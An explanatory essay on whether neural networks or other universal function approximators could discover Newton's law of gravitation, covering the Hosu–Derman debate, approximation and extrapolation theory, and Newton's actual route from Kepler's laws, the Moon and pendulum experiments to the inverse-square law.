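# Can a universal function approximator discover a new scientific law? Newton's law of gravitation as the test case

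## What is the disagreement about?

Newton's law of gravitation is a favourite example in an argument about whether machine learning can discover laws of nature. Isaac Newton published the law in 1687. It gives the force with which any two bodies attract each other, and in modern notation it is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between their centres, and G is a constant with the same value for every pair of bodies. Doubling one of the masses doubles the force. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, which is why people call it an inverse-square law.

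The question is whether a neural network, a kind of computer model that learns from examples, could have found this formula before Newton if given the right records. Some people think it clearly could, because such models are best at working out how one column of numbers depends on three others. Others think that anyone who had drawn up those columns would already have done the hard part. Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "found", "law" and "the right records", so it helps to define these terms before hearing either side.

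### Fitting, laws and theories

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. If the inputs are two masses and a distance, each unit in the first layer multiplies them by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, the prediction. The weights start out random, so the early predictions are poor. Training repeatedly compares predictions with known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

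This is a case of fitting, which means adjusting a model until it reproduces a relation between quantities that someone has already chosen and recorded. Drawing the best straight line through a scatter of points is also fitting, but a line has only two adjustable constants, while a neural network may have millions. A network with enough units can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Models with this property are called universal function approximators.

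Suppose a table has a thousand rows, each listing two masses, a distance and the force between the bodies. A network that trains on nine hundred rows and accurately predicts the force in the other hundred has fitted the relation well. But the network contains only weights, not a formula with G and r². One could get a formula by using symbolic regression instead, which searches for a short formula, built from given variables and operations, that fits the data.

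A law states a relation between quantities that is meant to hold beyond the observed cases. Ilya Nemenman (2020) describes science as detecting dependencies in data, summarising them, and using the summaries to predict the results of new experiments. Equations seem to be the easiest summaries to predict with, and people call them laws of nature when they apply broadly enough. Predicting outside the conditions covered by the training data is extrapolation, and ordinary machine learning offers no general guarantee that it will work. LessWrong's entry on *Machine learning*, for instance, describes learning from labelled examples as predicting the labels of new points "from the same distribution".

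A small calculation shows why extrapolation is hard. Choose units in which the force between two particular bodies is 1 at distance 1, and suppose that someone has measured it at distances 1, 2 and 4, getting 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The formula 1/r² fits perfectly. So does

1/r² + 0.05 (r − 1)(r − 2)(r − 4)

because the added term is zero at each of the three distances. At distance 3 the two formulas give 0.111 and 0.011. At distance 10 they give 0.01 and about 21.6. The three measurements cannot decide between them, and nor can any finite set of measurements rule out every rival of this sort. What decides is the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. A physicist's bias runs towards short formulas. A network's bias comes from its size and layout, its starting weights and the way it trains, and people choose most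 of those.

A theory is a set of concepts and laws from which people can derive many different phenomena. Newton's theory of motion, for example, includes both his law of gravitation and F = ma, which gives the acceleration a of a body of mass m under a force F.

The records also come in two kinds. Observational data are records of what happened without anyone setting the conditions, such as an astronomer's list of where Mars stood on successive nights. Experimental data come from deliberately setting or varying the conditions, as when someone hangs two lead balls at a series of distances and measures the pull at each. Newton had plenty of observational data about gravity, but the thousand-row table above is experimental.

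### The case for handing the data to a general model

*If Van der Waals was a neural network*, an essay George Hosu wrote in 2019 or later, is one of the more forthright statements of the optimistic side. Hosu, who was then working on machine-learning models that analyse other models, uses gases as his example and doesn't discuss gravitation, but his argument applies to it easily enough.

He starts from the ideal gas equation, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. Real gases depart from it. In the nineteenth century Johannes van der Waals collected measurements on the departures and proposed a better equation:

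(P + a n²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constants a and b differ from gas to gas and have to be determined for each one. Hosu asks what would have happened if van der Waals had taken the same measurements but trained a neural network on them instead of constructing an equation. The network would take the volume, temperature, amount and name of the gas and return the pressure. It would replace R, a and b with some equivalent in its weights, learned using the name attached to each measurement. Hosu expects it to predict at least as well as the equation does.

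He extends this to all tasks with numerical inputs and outputs, where he thinks there are almost no cases left in which decades of human model-building can match machine learning. People evolved to handle physical objects, and arithmetic came late, so it might make sense for scientists to collect, label and store data carefully and leave the mathematics to general models. Applied to gravitation, this would mean measuring the forces between bodies, training a network on the measurements, and using the network in place of Newton's formula.

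Hosu considers the objection that a person can look at van der Waals's equation, notice where its results go wrong, and infer both how to improve it and which measurements to take next. He grants that this is often true, but attributes it to the way people practise science. Scientists gather data, build a model, start treating the model as fact and lose track of the data. Their successors inherit a chain of slightly wrong models, and a person who understands the context of those models will naturally do better with them than a program will. The surviving records are also already expressed in human concepts. Hosu imagines two reports of one experiment in which particles strike a material. One gives the set-up and the microscope images, and the other gives the number and energy of the electrons and the names of the crystal structures before and after. A physicist would probably prefer the named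 structures, while an algorithm might do better with the images. He also complains that machine-learning models have no way to request different data.

Hosu ends the essay by calling its thesis one hypothesis among others and saying that he isn't certain of it. By about 2022, though, he was defending a more ambitious version, in which scientists would try general models first on any problem they could put into numbers, and theory would mainly supply the categories that let people measure and act. To test a model, one would train it on most of the data, predict the rest, and repeat with a different portion held back each time. A stricter variant holds back points that lie outside the region of the training data, or far from its centre, which at least partly tests extrapolation. If a model passes, Hosu doesn't mind whether anyone can make sense of its internal arithmetic.

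He conceded that a universal approximator trained on a dataset without further precautions often produces nonsense, since nature does seem to favour simple relations. He also accepted that most successes so far have used general models on top of hand-built theory, and that theory shaped how people encoded the data.

### The case that Newton was doing something else

In *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*, Emanuel Derman discusses the claim that a machine-learning program could have worked out the force between two masses as Newton did. Derman is an emeritus professor of financial engineering at Columbia University who spent his early career among physicists. He says only that he has heard "people" make this claim, and the essay is not a reply to Hosu. It is undated, but the list of posts on his website suggests that it appeared between October 2018 and his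 first posts about the pandemic. Similar claims were circulating at the time. *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019), by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis in Nautilus, was a sceptical answer to headlines like "AI Teaches Itself Laws of Physics".

Derman thinks these people misunderstand what Newton did. They imagine that he measured the force between masses at various distances and then ran a regression, fitting the force as a function of the masses and the distance. Newton had no such measurements, because the gravitational pull between objects of a manageable size was too weak for anyone at the time to detect. According to Derman, he worked instead from the regularities that Johannes Kepler had found in the motions of the planets: they move in ellipses, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's period is proportional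 to the cube of its distance from the Sun.

Derman's other point doesn't depend on the history and is probably more important. Even a perfect inverse-square law for the force does not determine how a planet moves without a law connecting force to motion. Suppose that bodies moved in the direction of the force on them, at a speed proportional to it, as a cart moves through thick mud. Then the Sun's inverse-square pull would bring every planet straight in. Under F = ma, the same pull changes a planet's velocity, and a planet that is already travelling sideways can go round the Sun indefinitely. So the ellipses follow from the two laws together, with calculus to connect them, and in Derman's account, Newton had to come up with all of it.

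For Derman, a program that did something comparable to Newton's achievement would start with Kepler's laws, arrive at both a force law and a law of motion, work out their joint consequences, and show that these include Kepler's laws, all by regression. He calls this prospect "a wild fantasy", both for Newton's laws and for Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, though he thinks machine learning is otherwise excellent and may be useful in medicine.

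Derman thinks the laws came from intuition, and he quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes in support. Keynes, who had studied Newton's private papers, thought Newton's special gift was to hold a problem in his mind until he saw through it, and that the proofs came afterwards. This is consistent with Derman's earlier article, *The Power of Statistics* (2014), which described physicists as people who form hypotheses and theories and then use statistics to confirm or deny them. He worried about the growing habit of treating statistics as a source of knowledge in its own right. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* raises a milder concern. It describes scientific explanation as consisting of first principles and step-by-step models, which human experts must supply at present, sometimes guided by the results of a statistical model.

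### Three things that a choice of data can fix

Hosu and Derman give the machine different starting points. In Hosu's scheme, a person has already measured the relevant quantities, and a network finds how they are related. In Derman's version of the challenge, nobody has measured any force, and the program has to come up with the concept of force before it can relate it to anything. Whether Hosu's network would be discovering a law or only filling in the details of one depends on how much the person who took the measurements had already built into the data.

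The data-collection design is the measurer's choice of which quantities to record, under which conditions and with what precision. A design can fix three separate things that are easy to confuse.

The dataset limits what a model can learn. If a table has columns only for two masses, distance and force, a model trained on it can't use colour, temperature or speed. The dataset also fixes the conditions, such as the range of distances and whether anyone varied the masses while keeping the distance constant. It can fix the form of the answer too. Once someone has marked force as the output and the other three columns as inputs, the answer will be a function that takes two masses and a distance and gives a force. A universal approximator doesn't restrict the shape of that function, but no function of that form, however accurate, contains F = ma, which also involves acceleration.

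| What the design fixes | Table of masses, distances and forces | Astronomers' records of the planets |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Mass, distance, force | Direction in the sky, time |
| Conditions | Whatever the experimenter sets up | Whatever orbits the planets happen to have |
| Form of the answer | Force as a function of the other three | Open: future positions, a curve, a law of force |

Sceptics who say that the person who designed the dataset had already encoded the hypothesis could mean that the designer chose the quantities, chose the conditions under which they were measured, or fixed the form of the answer. If choosing the quantities is enough, the case for the network looks weak, because a table of forces and distances already reflects the idea that bodies pull on each other and that the pull depends on how far apart they are. If the designer must have fixed the form of the answer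 in some detail, the case is much stronger. The choice of columns alone is compatible with a force that falls off as 1/r, as 1/r³ or in some way that no one has written down, so the network would be the one to single out the inverse square. Choosing the conditions falls somewhere in between, because an experimenter who varies only the distance has guessed that distance matters but not how.

Hosu's later position already leaves the choice of what to measure to theory, so he could accept that the quantities depend on some hypothesis and change his position very little. Derman would still object even if he were persuaded that the table didn't depend on any hypothesis. He would say that Newton never had the table, and that a formula for the force is only half of what Newton needed.

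## What does the universal approximation theorem guarantee?

Hosu's case for handing the data to a general model relies on neural networks being universal function approximators, though in *If Van der Waals was a neural network* he accepts any other good "universal function estimator". The universal approximation theorem concerns what a network could represent with well-chosen weights, which is narrower than the ability to learn anything that the name might suggest.

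### The theorem and its conditions

Take a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. It computes

g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + c₂σ(a₂·x + b₂) + … + c_N σ(a_N·x + b_N)

where x is the list of inputs, N is the number of units, the a's, b's and c's are the weights, and σ is the nonlinear function that every unit applies. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region K, and let ε be any positive number, however small. If σ is continuous and is not a polynomial, then there are some N and some weights for which g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x in K.

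George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for S-shaped functions σ, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) outlines his proof by contradiction. If there were a continuous function that no such network could approximate, there would have to be a nonzero signed measure for which the integral of every possible unit is zero. Cybenko showed that no such measure exists when σ is S-shaped. The proof shows that suitable weights exist without producing any. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem in the same year for a wider class of units. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that polynomials are the only continuous σ that fail. For example, if each unit squares its input, the network's output is always a quadratic, however many units it has.

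Newton's formula meets the theorem's conditions only on some regions. The function 1/r² is continuous at every distance except zero, where it becomes infinite, so the region K must exclude zero. K must be closed as well as bounded, which rules out regions such as the distances greater than 0 and up to 1. The force grows without limit there, but any particular network has a largest output on that region, so none can stay within ε of the force. Because K must be bounded, it can be the distances from 1 to 10, or from 1 to a billion, but not all distances.

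Building a network by hand shows what "enough units" means. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output stays at zero up to some distance and then follows a straight line. Each ReLU adds one bend to the network's graph, and N of them can trace a curve with N straight pieces. For 1/r² between 1 and 10, 78 pieces of equal length keep the error within 0.01, and 780 keep it within 0.0001. Placing more of the bends at short distances, where the curve is steepest, reduces the number of units needed for an error of 0.01 to 8. The number of units therefore depends heavily on where the weights put the bends, which the theorem doesn't specify.

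Simpler methods are also universal approximators. Polynomials are, if they can have any number of terms. So is a table of forces at different distances, if the reader uses the nearest entry and the spacing can be as fine as needed.

### Getting from existence to learning

*Automating Science with AI?* uses the theorem to argue that machine learning could in principle do all of science. It treats doing science as a function, so if any network approximates that function too crudely, the theorem guarantees that a better one exists. The essay adds that the approximation needn't be perfect, since engineers build sound bridges with classical physics, which is only approximately true.

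If doing science is a continuous function of numerical inputs over a bounded region, a neural network that approximates it may exist. But one could make the same argument for a printed table of inputs and outputs, and few people would conclude that a table could do science. Someone who already knows the entries has to fill in the table. Discovering Newton's law would require a procedure that finds good weights from the available records when nobody knows the function in advance.

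This is also the main objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which grants that networks can represent the relevant functions but argues that this doesn't show they can learn them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates the problems more clearly. The network has to be able to represent a good function, training has to find it, and the function that training finds has to work on cases outside the sample. Approximation theory deals only with the first problem.

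Training can fail to find a good network even when one exists. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for some classification problems an accurate and stable network exists, yet training with any fixed layout gives either an inaccurate network or one whose answers flip when the input changes slightly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that, under some conditions, networks trained by the usual method fail on functions that other algorithms can learn. It also shows that for any family of yes/no functions that some algorithm can learn in reasonable time, one can construct a network of manageable size that learns them by ordinary training. So training can succeed, but its success depends on choices that the approximation theorem leaves open.

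### How many examples does gravitation take?

For Newton's law there is a theorem about learning as well as representation. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions*, considered k bodies that attract each other gravitationally. The inputs are the masses and positions of all the bodies, and the outputs are the forces on them. Written in terms of positions, the force on body 1 from body 2 is

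F = m₁m₂ (x₂ − x₁) / r³

in units where G is 1. The cube is not a different law. The arrow x₂ − x₁ from one body to the other has length r, so the size of the force is still m₁m₂/r².

They proved that a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained in the usual way, can learn these forces to within an average error ε from k^O(ln(k/ε)) examples, where O stands for a constant factor in the exponent. For a fixed ε, the number of examples grows faster than any fixed power of k but more slowly than an exponential.

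The proof assumes a fixed ratio R between the largest and smallest distances. Over that range, a polynomial in r² can stay close to 1/r³, and there are bounds on how many examples a wide network needs to learn a polynomial. The polynomial needs roughly R² ln(k²/ε) terms, so the difficulty rises steeply as the range widens. The bound is useless as a practical estimate. For five bodies, R = 10 and an error of 0.01, the explicit formula in the proof gives a number of examples with more than three thousand digits.

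Real networks need far fewer. Agarwala and colleagues placed between 5 and 400 bodies at random in a cube, each at least 0.1 from a target body, and calculated the force on the target along one axis. They generated 5 million examples this way and kept a tenth for testing. Networks with 1,000 ReLUs predicted the force with errors that were small compared with the range of forces, even for hundreds of bodies. A network with exponential units did worse as the number of bodies grew, and at about 400 its error exceeded half the range. None of the networks learned well when R was not fixed.

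This is good evidence that the gravitational force isn't an unusually hard function to fit. If someone in 1680 had had a large table of masses, positions and forces, a network could have predicted the missing entries. But the researchers produced their table from Newton's formula, so the network learned a known function from examples labelled with the right answers. Derman's complaint was that Newton had no such labels. The guarantee also covers only average error on new examples drawn in the same way as the old ones, so it doesn't extend to bodies much closer together or further apart than those in the examples.

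### Beyond the data

The universal approximation theorem doesn't constrain what a network does outside the region K. For ReLU networks, though, we can work it out. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output is zero on one side of a single bend and a straight line on the other. Far enough out, beyond all the bends, the network's output is therefore a straight line.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the straight line usually begins almost immediately outside the training data. They proved that the predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, for an idealised network with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitesimal training steps. They then trained ordinary networks in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings, and measured how straight each network's predictions were just outside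 the data in 5,000 random directions. For networks trained on simple nonlinear functions, the usual measure of straightness, which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases.

The planets make a convenient example. Measure distances in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and accelerations in units of the Earth's, so that a planet at distance r accelerates towards the Sun at 1/r². Saturn, the outermost planet known in Newton's day, is at about 9.5 AU. There, 1/r² is 0.0111 and is falling by 0.00233 per AU. Suppose that a network has fitted the curve perfectly as far as Saturn and continues in a straight line with the same slope. The predicted pull disappears at about 14 AU. At Neptune, 30 AU from the Sun, the prediction is

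0.0111 − 20.5 × 0.00233 ≈ −0.037

The negative sign means that the Sun would repel Neptune. The true value is +0.0011, so the prediction is also about 33 times too large in magnitude. A real network might continue beyond the data at a somewhat different slope, but it would still fail, because any downward line eventually drops below zero and a flat one gives the same pull at every distance.

Other fitting methods have the same problem. A polynomial fitted to the positions of an orbiting body, an example from *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand*, works over the fitted range but fails very quickly outside it, and more severely than the straight line does.

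Xu and colleagues also identified when ReLU networks do extrapolate. If the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin, the network learns that function everywhere. If the data leave out some directions, or one input never changes, the errors are much larger. Networks with other activation functions can extrapolate functions that resemble their activation function. For example, networks with S-shaped tanh units extrapolated the tanh function well but not other functions.

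The same paper includes a test on gravitation. The researchers simulated systems of three bodies, one much heavier than the others, and trained a network to predict each body's velocity a moment later from the masses, positions and velocities. During training the bodies were always at least 30 metres apart. The network extrapolated poorly in one test where they were between 1 and 20 metres apart, and in another where the masses were up to twice as large as in training. Extrapolation improved when the researchers added an input for each pair of bodies, equal to the mass of the other body times (x₂ − x₁)/r³.

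They point out that the extra input contains no new information, because anyone could calculate it from the masses and positions. That is true, but it is also Newton's law with the constant left out. All the network has left to do is add up the contributions, multiply by a constant and add the result to the old velocity, which is a linear task. (Training networks on orbits raises further problems, which come later.)

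A weaker hint would be enough for the planets. If one gives a network the logarithm of the distance and asks for the logarithm of the acceleration, the inverse-square law becomes

ln a = −2 ln r

which is a straight line, so a ReLU network that continues straight past Saturn will be right about Neptune. Whoever takes the logarithms has bet that the acceleration depends on some power of the distance, but has left the data to determine which power.

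### A learner with no bias

The straight line at Saturn comes from the network's inductive bias, which suits gravitation poorly. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out doing better with a learner that has no bias and follows the data alone.

Suppose the pull between two bodies could be either strong or weak at each of four distances. There are then 16 possible rules. Measuring the pull at three distances eliminates 14 of them, and the remaining two disagree about the fourth. If all 16 rules were equally likely to begin with, strong and weak are still equally likely at the fourth distance, whatever the first three measurements were.

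David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes it, every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen cases, averaged over all possible yes/no problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version where a learner choosing among ten answers is wrong nine times in ten, however much training data it has. A learner that treated every function as equally plausible would therefore learn nothing about the force at distances nobody had measured, so any learner that successfully predicts the force there must favour some functions over others.

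The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner needs a bias, but it doesn't follow that someone has to supply the particular law. The theorem assumes that all functions are equally likely, which makes past observations irrelevant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption "absurd when applied to any real world situations". It proposes assuming instead that the world has some structure, without specifying what kind, and preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Solomonoff induction makes this precise by giving more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can generate. Nobody can run it in full, because the weights are not computable, and what counts as short depends to some extent on the programming language. But a preference for simplicity would favour 1/r² over 1/r² plus a cubic polynomial, without any built-in knowledge of gravitation.

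Large networks may already have something like this preference. According to *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, models with slightly more parameters than examples tend to give nonsense on new inputs, while much larger ones do better because the functions available to them include simpler ones that fit the examples. This helps most between the data points. Beyond Saturn, the simplest continuation for the ReLU network is still a straight line.

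### Holding back the distant points

Hosu addresses worries about extrapolation with a stricter version of his test, which holds back the points furthest out. For the planets, one could train a model on Mercury to Jupiter and test it on Saturn.

The test would catch the straight-line failure. A line tangent to the curve at Jupiter (5.2 AU) predicts −0.024 for Saturn, but the true value is 0.011. The modeller would know something was wrong and could try logarithms or a different kind of unit. Ordinary cross-validation could miss the problem because it holds back points at random, and most of them would lie among the training points.

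But passing a test at Saturn is evidence only about distances up to Saturn's. Suppose the true acceleration were 1/r² − 0.00001r. A model that had learned 1/r² would be wrong by less than 1% at Saturn, so it would pass if the measurements were accurate to 1%. At Neptune its prediction would be more than a third too high, and at about 46 AU it would predict a pull where there was none. Expecting a model that passes at Saturn to work at Neptune means assuming that the true law has no term like this, which is tiny at Saturn but large farther out. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly argues that scientists' trust in cross-validation must amount to a bias towards some functions over others. The bias is probably a good one, but testing on held-out points doesn't remove the need for it.

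Testing a model on held-back data also can't reveal errors that those data share with the training data. If the same faulty instrument produced both, a model can reproduce the fault and pass. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), from Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, recommends checking data quality, acknowledging the role of subjective judgement, and opening the model to wider peer review. The test also can't distinguish between laws that fit all the recorded orbits equally well, including the held-back planet's.

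If a modeller tries fifty networks and keeps the one that does best on Saturn, they have used Saturn to choose the model, so it is no longer an independent test. A new planet would provide one, preferably further out than any in the table.

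## How did Newton reach the inverse-square law, and from what data?

Newton took most of his data from astronomers. The best records came from Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who measured the directions of the planets in the sky until his death in 1601, usually to within about two arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.) Tycho believed that the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Copernicus had the Earth circling the Sun, but both systems put the planets, Sun and Earth in the same positions relative to one another, so Tycho's records were just as useful to people who thought he was wrong, including his assistant Johannes Kepler.

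### Kepler's eight arcminutes

Kepler wanted to find the orbit of Mars, but Tycho's records gave only the planet's direction as seen from Earth, which Kepler believed was also moving. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from a Tufts University course, explains that nobody could derive an orbit from these directions without first assuming something about its shape.

Kepler first tried a circular orbit with the Sun away from the centre. He assumed that Mars would appear to move at a steady rate when seen from the equant, a point on the opposite side of the centre from the Sun. For data he used 12 oppositions, the moments when the Earth lies directly between Mars and the Sun, because Mars is then in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. Four oppositions were enough to determine the model, after 70 rounds of trial and error, and he checked it against the other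 eight. The average misfit was about 50 arcseconds, or less than one arcminute. The largest was just over two arcminutes, about the size of the errors in Tycho's observations.

So the model had passed a test on held-back data, of the kind Hosu recommends, but was still wrong. Kepler could also work out distances by comparing views of Mars from different points on the Earth's orbit. These distances put the centre of the circle about halfway from the Sun to the equant, but in the model it was more than 0.6 of the way. Moving the centre to the halfway point made the directions wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. Earlier astronomers, who tolerated errors of 10 arcminutes, might have accepted that, but Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements and rejected the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* (2011) quotes him crediting those eight minutes with having "led the way to the reformation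 of all of astronomy".

He then gave up circular orbits. He thought that the Sun moved the planets by something like magnetism, and he wanted a plausible physical cause for any orbit he proposed. His physics was wrong, but it led him to measure from the Sun itself, whereas earlier astronomers had measured from the centre of the Earth's orbit. In 1609 he published the law of equal areas (the area law) and his finding that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. In 1619 he published the period law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances from the Sun.

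These laws were not settled when Newton began working with them. The historian and philosopher of science George Smith points out in *Closing the Loop* that in 1680 Newton knew of seven methods for calculating planetary orbits. All were accurate to around five arcminutes, but only two used the area law. All seven used ellipses, but this was weak evidence for elliptical orbits because the orbits are so close to circles. Mars's orbit is less than half a percent narrower than it is long.

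### From periods to the inverse square

Newton first connected the period law with an inverse square while Cambridge was closed for the plague between 1665 and 1667, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*. The calculation is short if the orbits are circles. A planet at distance r with period T moves at speed

v = 2πr/T

Its speed stays the same but its direction turns through a full circle in each period. If we draw the velocity as an arrow of length v, the tip of the arrow travels round a circle of circumference 2πv in time T. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, so

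a = 2πv/T = 4π²r/T²

and the acceleration always points towards the Sun. The period law says that T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives

a = 4π²/(kr²)

so the acceleration falls off as the square of the distance.

Newton published his full argument in 1687 in *The Mathematical Principles* (the *Principia*). Its third book lists the planets' periods and the distances that Kepler had worked out from observations. The table below gives distances (r) in AU, periods (T) in years, and accelerations as multiples of the Earth's, so each acceleration equals r/T².

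| Planet | Distance r | Period T | r/T² | 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 6.69 | 6.64 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.914 | 1.908 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.4307 | 0.4308 |
| Jupiter | 5.197 | 11.86 | 0.03693 | 0.03703 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.46 | 0.01096 | 0.01106 |

The last two columns agree to within 1% for every planet. But the planets don't move in perfect circles at constant speed, and Newton knew it, so this argument shows only that the inverse square is roughly right. He had two more arguments, one for the direction of the force and one for the exponent.

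### Which way the force points

A planet that feels no force moves in a straight line at constant speed. Over short, equal intervals of time, the lines from the Sun to its successive positions form triangles with equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal. A kick straight towards the Sun at the end of one interval shifts the planet's next position parallel to the line between the planet and the Sun at the moment of the kick. Sliding one corner of a triangle parallel to the opposite side doesn't change its area, so the areas stay equal. A kick that wasn't along that line would make them unequal.

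A planet therefore obeys the area law if and only if the force on it points at the Sun, no matter how the strength of the force depends on distance. Newton also proved an approximate version, in which nearly equal areas imply a force pointing nearly at the Sun. He needed it because he didn't think real planets obeyed the area law perfectly.

### Orbits that don't rotate

The argument for the exponent is Proposition 45 of the first book. Suppose that the acceleration towards the Sun is proportional to rⁿ, so that the inverse square is n = −2. A planet in a nearly circular orbit goes round the Sun and also drifts slightly in and out. In modern notation, if it goes round at angular speed Ω and is a small distance x outside the circle, its drift obeys

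x″ = −(3 + n)Ω²x

The 3 comes from the area law, which makes the planet's tendency to fly outwards fall as 1/r³, and the n comes from the change in the Sun's pull. This is the equation of a swinging pendulum, and its solution goes in and out √(3 + n) times per revolution. Between one visit to the farthest point of its orbit and the next, the planet travels through an angle of

360°/√(3 + n)

For n = −2, a planet travels exactly 360° from one farthest point to the next, so the farthest point stays where it is. If n were −2.01, the angle would be 361.8°, and the farthest point of Mars's orbit would move by about 96° in a century, which astronomers would have noticed. The planets' farthest points seemed to be at rest, so the exponent had to be very close to −2. This test is much more precise than comparing periods, but it applies to each orbit separately. The period law shows that the same constant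 works for all the planets, as though each were responding to a single source.

Newton never inferred the inverse square from the ellipse, though textbooks often do and Derman puts the ellipse first among the regularities Newton started from. An exact ellipse can result from an inverse-square force towards a focus, or from a force towards the centre that grows in proportion to distance. The planets' orbits are so nearly circular that the foci lie close to the centre, so a nearly elliptical orbit doesn't imply a nearly inverse-square force. According to Smith, this is why Newton avoided the inference.

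The farthest point of the Moon's orbit advances by about 3° per revolution, which gives an exponent of −2 4/243 instead of exactly −2. Newton attributed the difference to the Sun's pull, but the solar effect he assumed was twice the one he calculated later in the same book. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut resolved the discrepancy two decades after Newton's death.

### The Moon and the stone

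The planets show how the Sun's pull varies with distance. The Earth has only one moon, so Newton couldn't compare periods to find out how the Earth's pull varies. He compared the Moon with a falling body instead.

The Moon is about 384,400 km away, or 60 Earth radii, and circles the Earth in 27.3 days. The formula 4π²r/T² gives the Moon an acceleration of 0.00272 m/s². A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.81 m/s², which is about 3,600, or 60 squared, times as much.

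Taking the Moon to be 60 Earth radii away, Newton calculated that if it stopped moving sideways, it would fall about 15 1/12 Paris feet in its first minute (a Paris foot is about 32 cm). Under an inverse-square law, gravity near the ground should be 60 × 60 times stronger, so a body there should fall the same distance in one second. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had already measured gravity in Paris with a pendulum, and his result agreed with Newton's prediction to within a twelfth of an inch. This close agreement depended partly on the choice of distance. Most of the estimates Newton listed were between 59 and 60½ Earth radii, and using 60½ instead of 60 would have raised the prediction by 2.5%. He chose 60 because his calculation treated the Earth as standing still, and he noted that the distance would be about 60½ if both bodies moved round their common centre of gravity.

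The test also relies on measuring distance from the Earth's centre, which is not obviously right for a stone with some of the Earth just beneath it and the rest thousands of miles away. Newton admitted he had doubted whether the inverse-square law held exactly so close to the surface, until he proved that a sphere whose density varies only with depth attracts other bodies as if all its matter were at its centre.

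Equal accelerations don't prove that the force on the Moon is the same force that makes stones fall. Newton argued that if they were different, a falling stone would feel both and fall twice as far in a second as stones really do. The philosopher Howard Stein (1990), in *From the Phenomena of Motions to the Forces of Nature*, asked what Newton meant by calling one force "the very same" as another, and noted that Newton cited two of his rules of reasoning here. The rules are to admit no more causes than we need to explain what we see, and to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. Newton needed these rules, as well as the measurements, to conclude that the two forces are the same.

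### How the masses got into the formula

The argument so far concerns only accelerations, and the Moon's acceleration of 0.00272 m/s² is compatible with any lunar mass. The law also includes the two masses, m₁ and m₂.

Newton included the mass of the attracted body in his law because his pendulum experiments showed that the force on a body near the Earth is proportional to its mass. He hung two identical round wooden boxes on 11-foot threads, filled one with wood, and fixed an equal weight of gold at the centre of the other. Pendulums of the same length swing in step only if the ratio of weight to mass is the same in both, and these swung in step for a long time. He repeated the test with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. He wrote that he could have seen a difference of one part in a thousand, and he saw none.

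He extended this to celestial bodies using Jupiter's moons. If one of them accelerated towards the Sun even a thousandth more or less than Jupiter did, the centre of its orbit would be displaced from Jupiter by about a fifth of the outermost moon's distance from the planet. Astronomers saw no such offset.

The mass of the attracting body came from Newton's third law of motion, which says that when one body pushes or pulls another, the other pushes or pulls back equally hard. The Sun's pull on Jupiter is proportional to Jupiter's mass. If Jupiter pulls other bodies in the same way, its pull on the Sun is proportional to the Sun's mass. By the third law, the two pulls are equal, so both are proportional to both masses, which gives

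F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, objected to this step. Newton had tested the third law on colliding bodies, but he was assuming that Jupiter and the Sun act directly on each other. Huygens thought an unseen medium might push Jupiter instead, in which case the medium, rather than the Sun, could take up the reaction. Newton replied that an objection should come from an experiment, not from a mere hypothesis.

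Newton could use the law to calculate a planet's mass from the orbit of one of its moons. If the moon orbits at distance r with period T, the planet's mass is proportional to r³/T². Newton's figures for Jupiter's outermost known moon give Jupiter a mass of 1/1067 of the Sun's, compared with the modern figure of 1/1047. Mercury, Venus and Mars had no known moons, so he couldn't find their masses this way. The method gives only ratios of masses, so it doesn't determine G.

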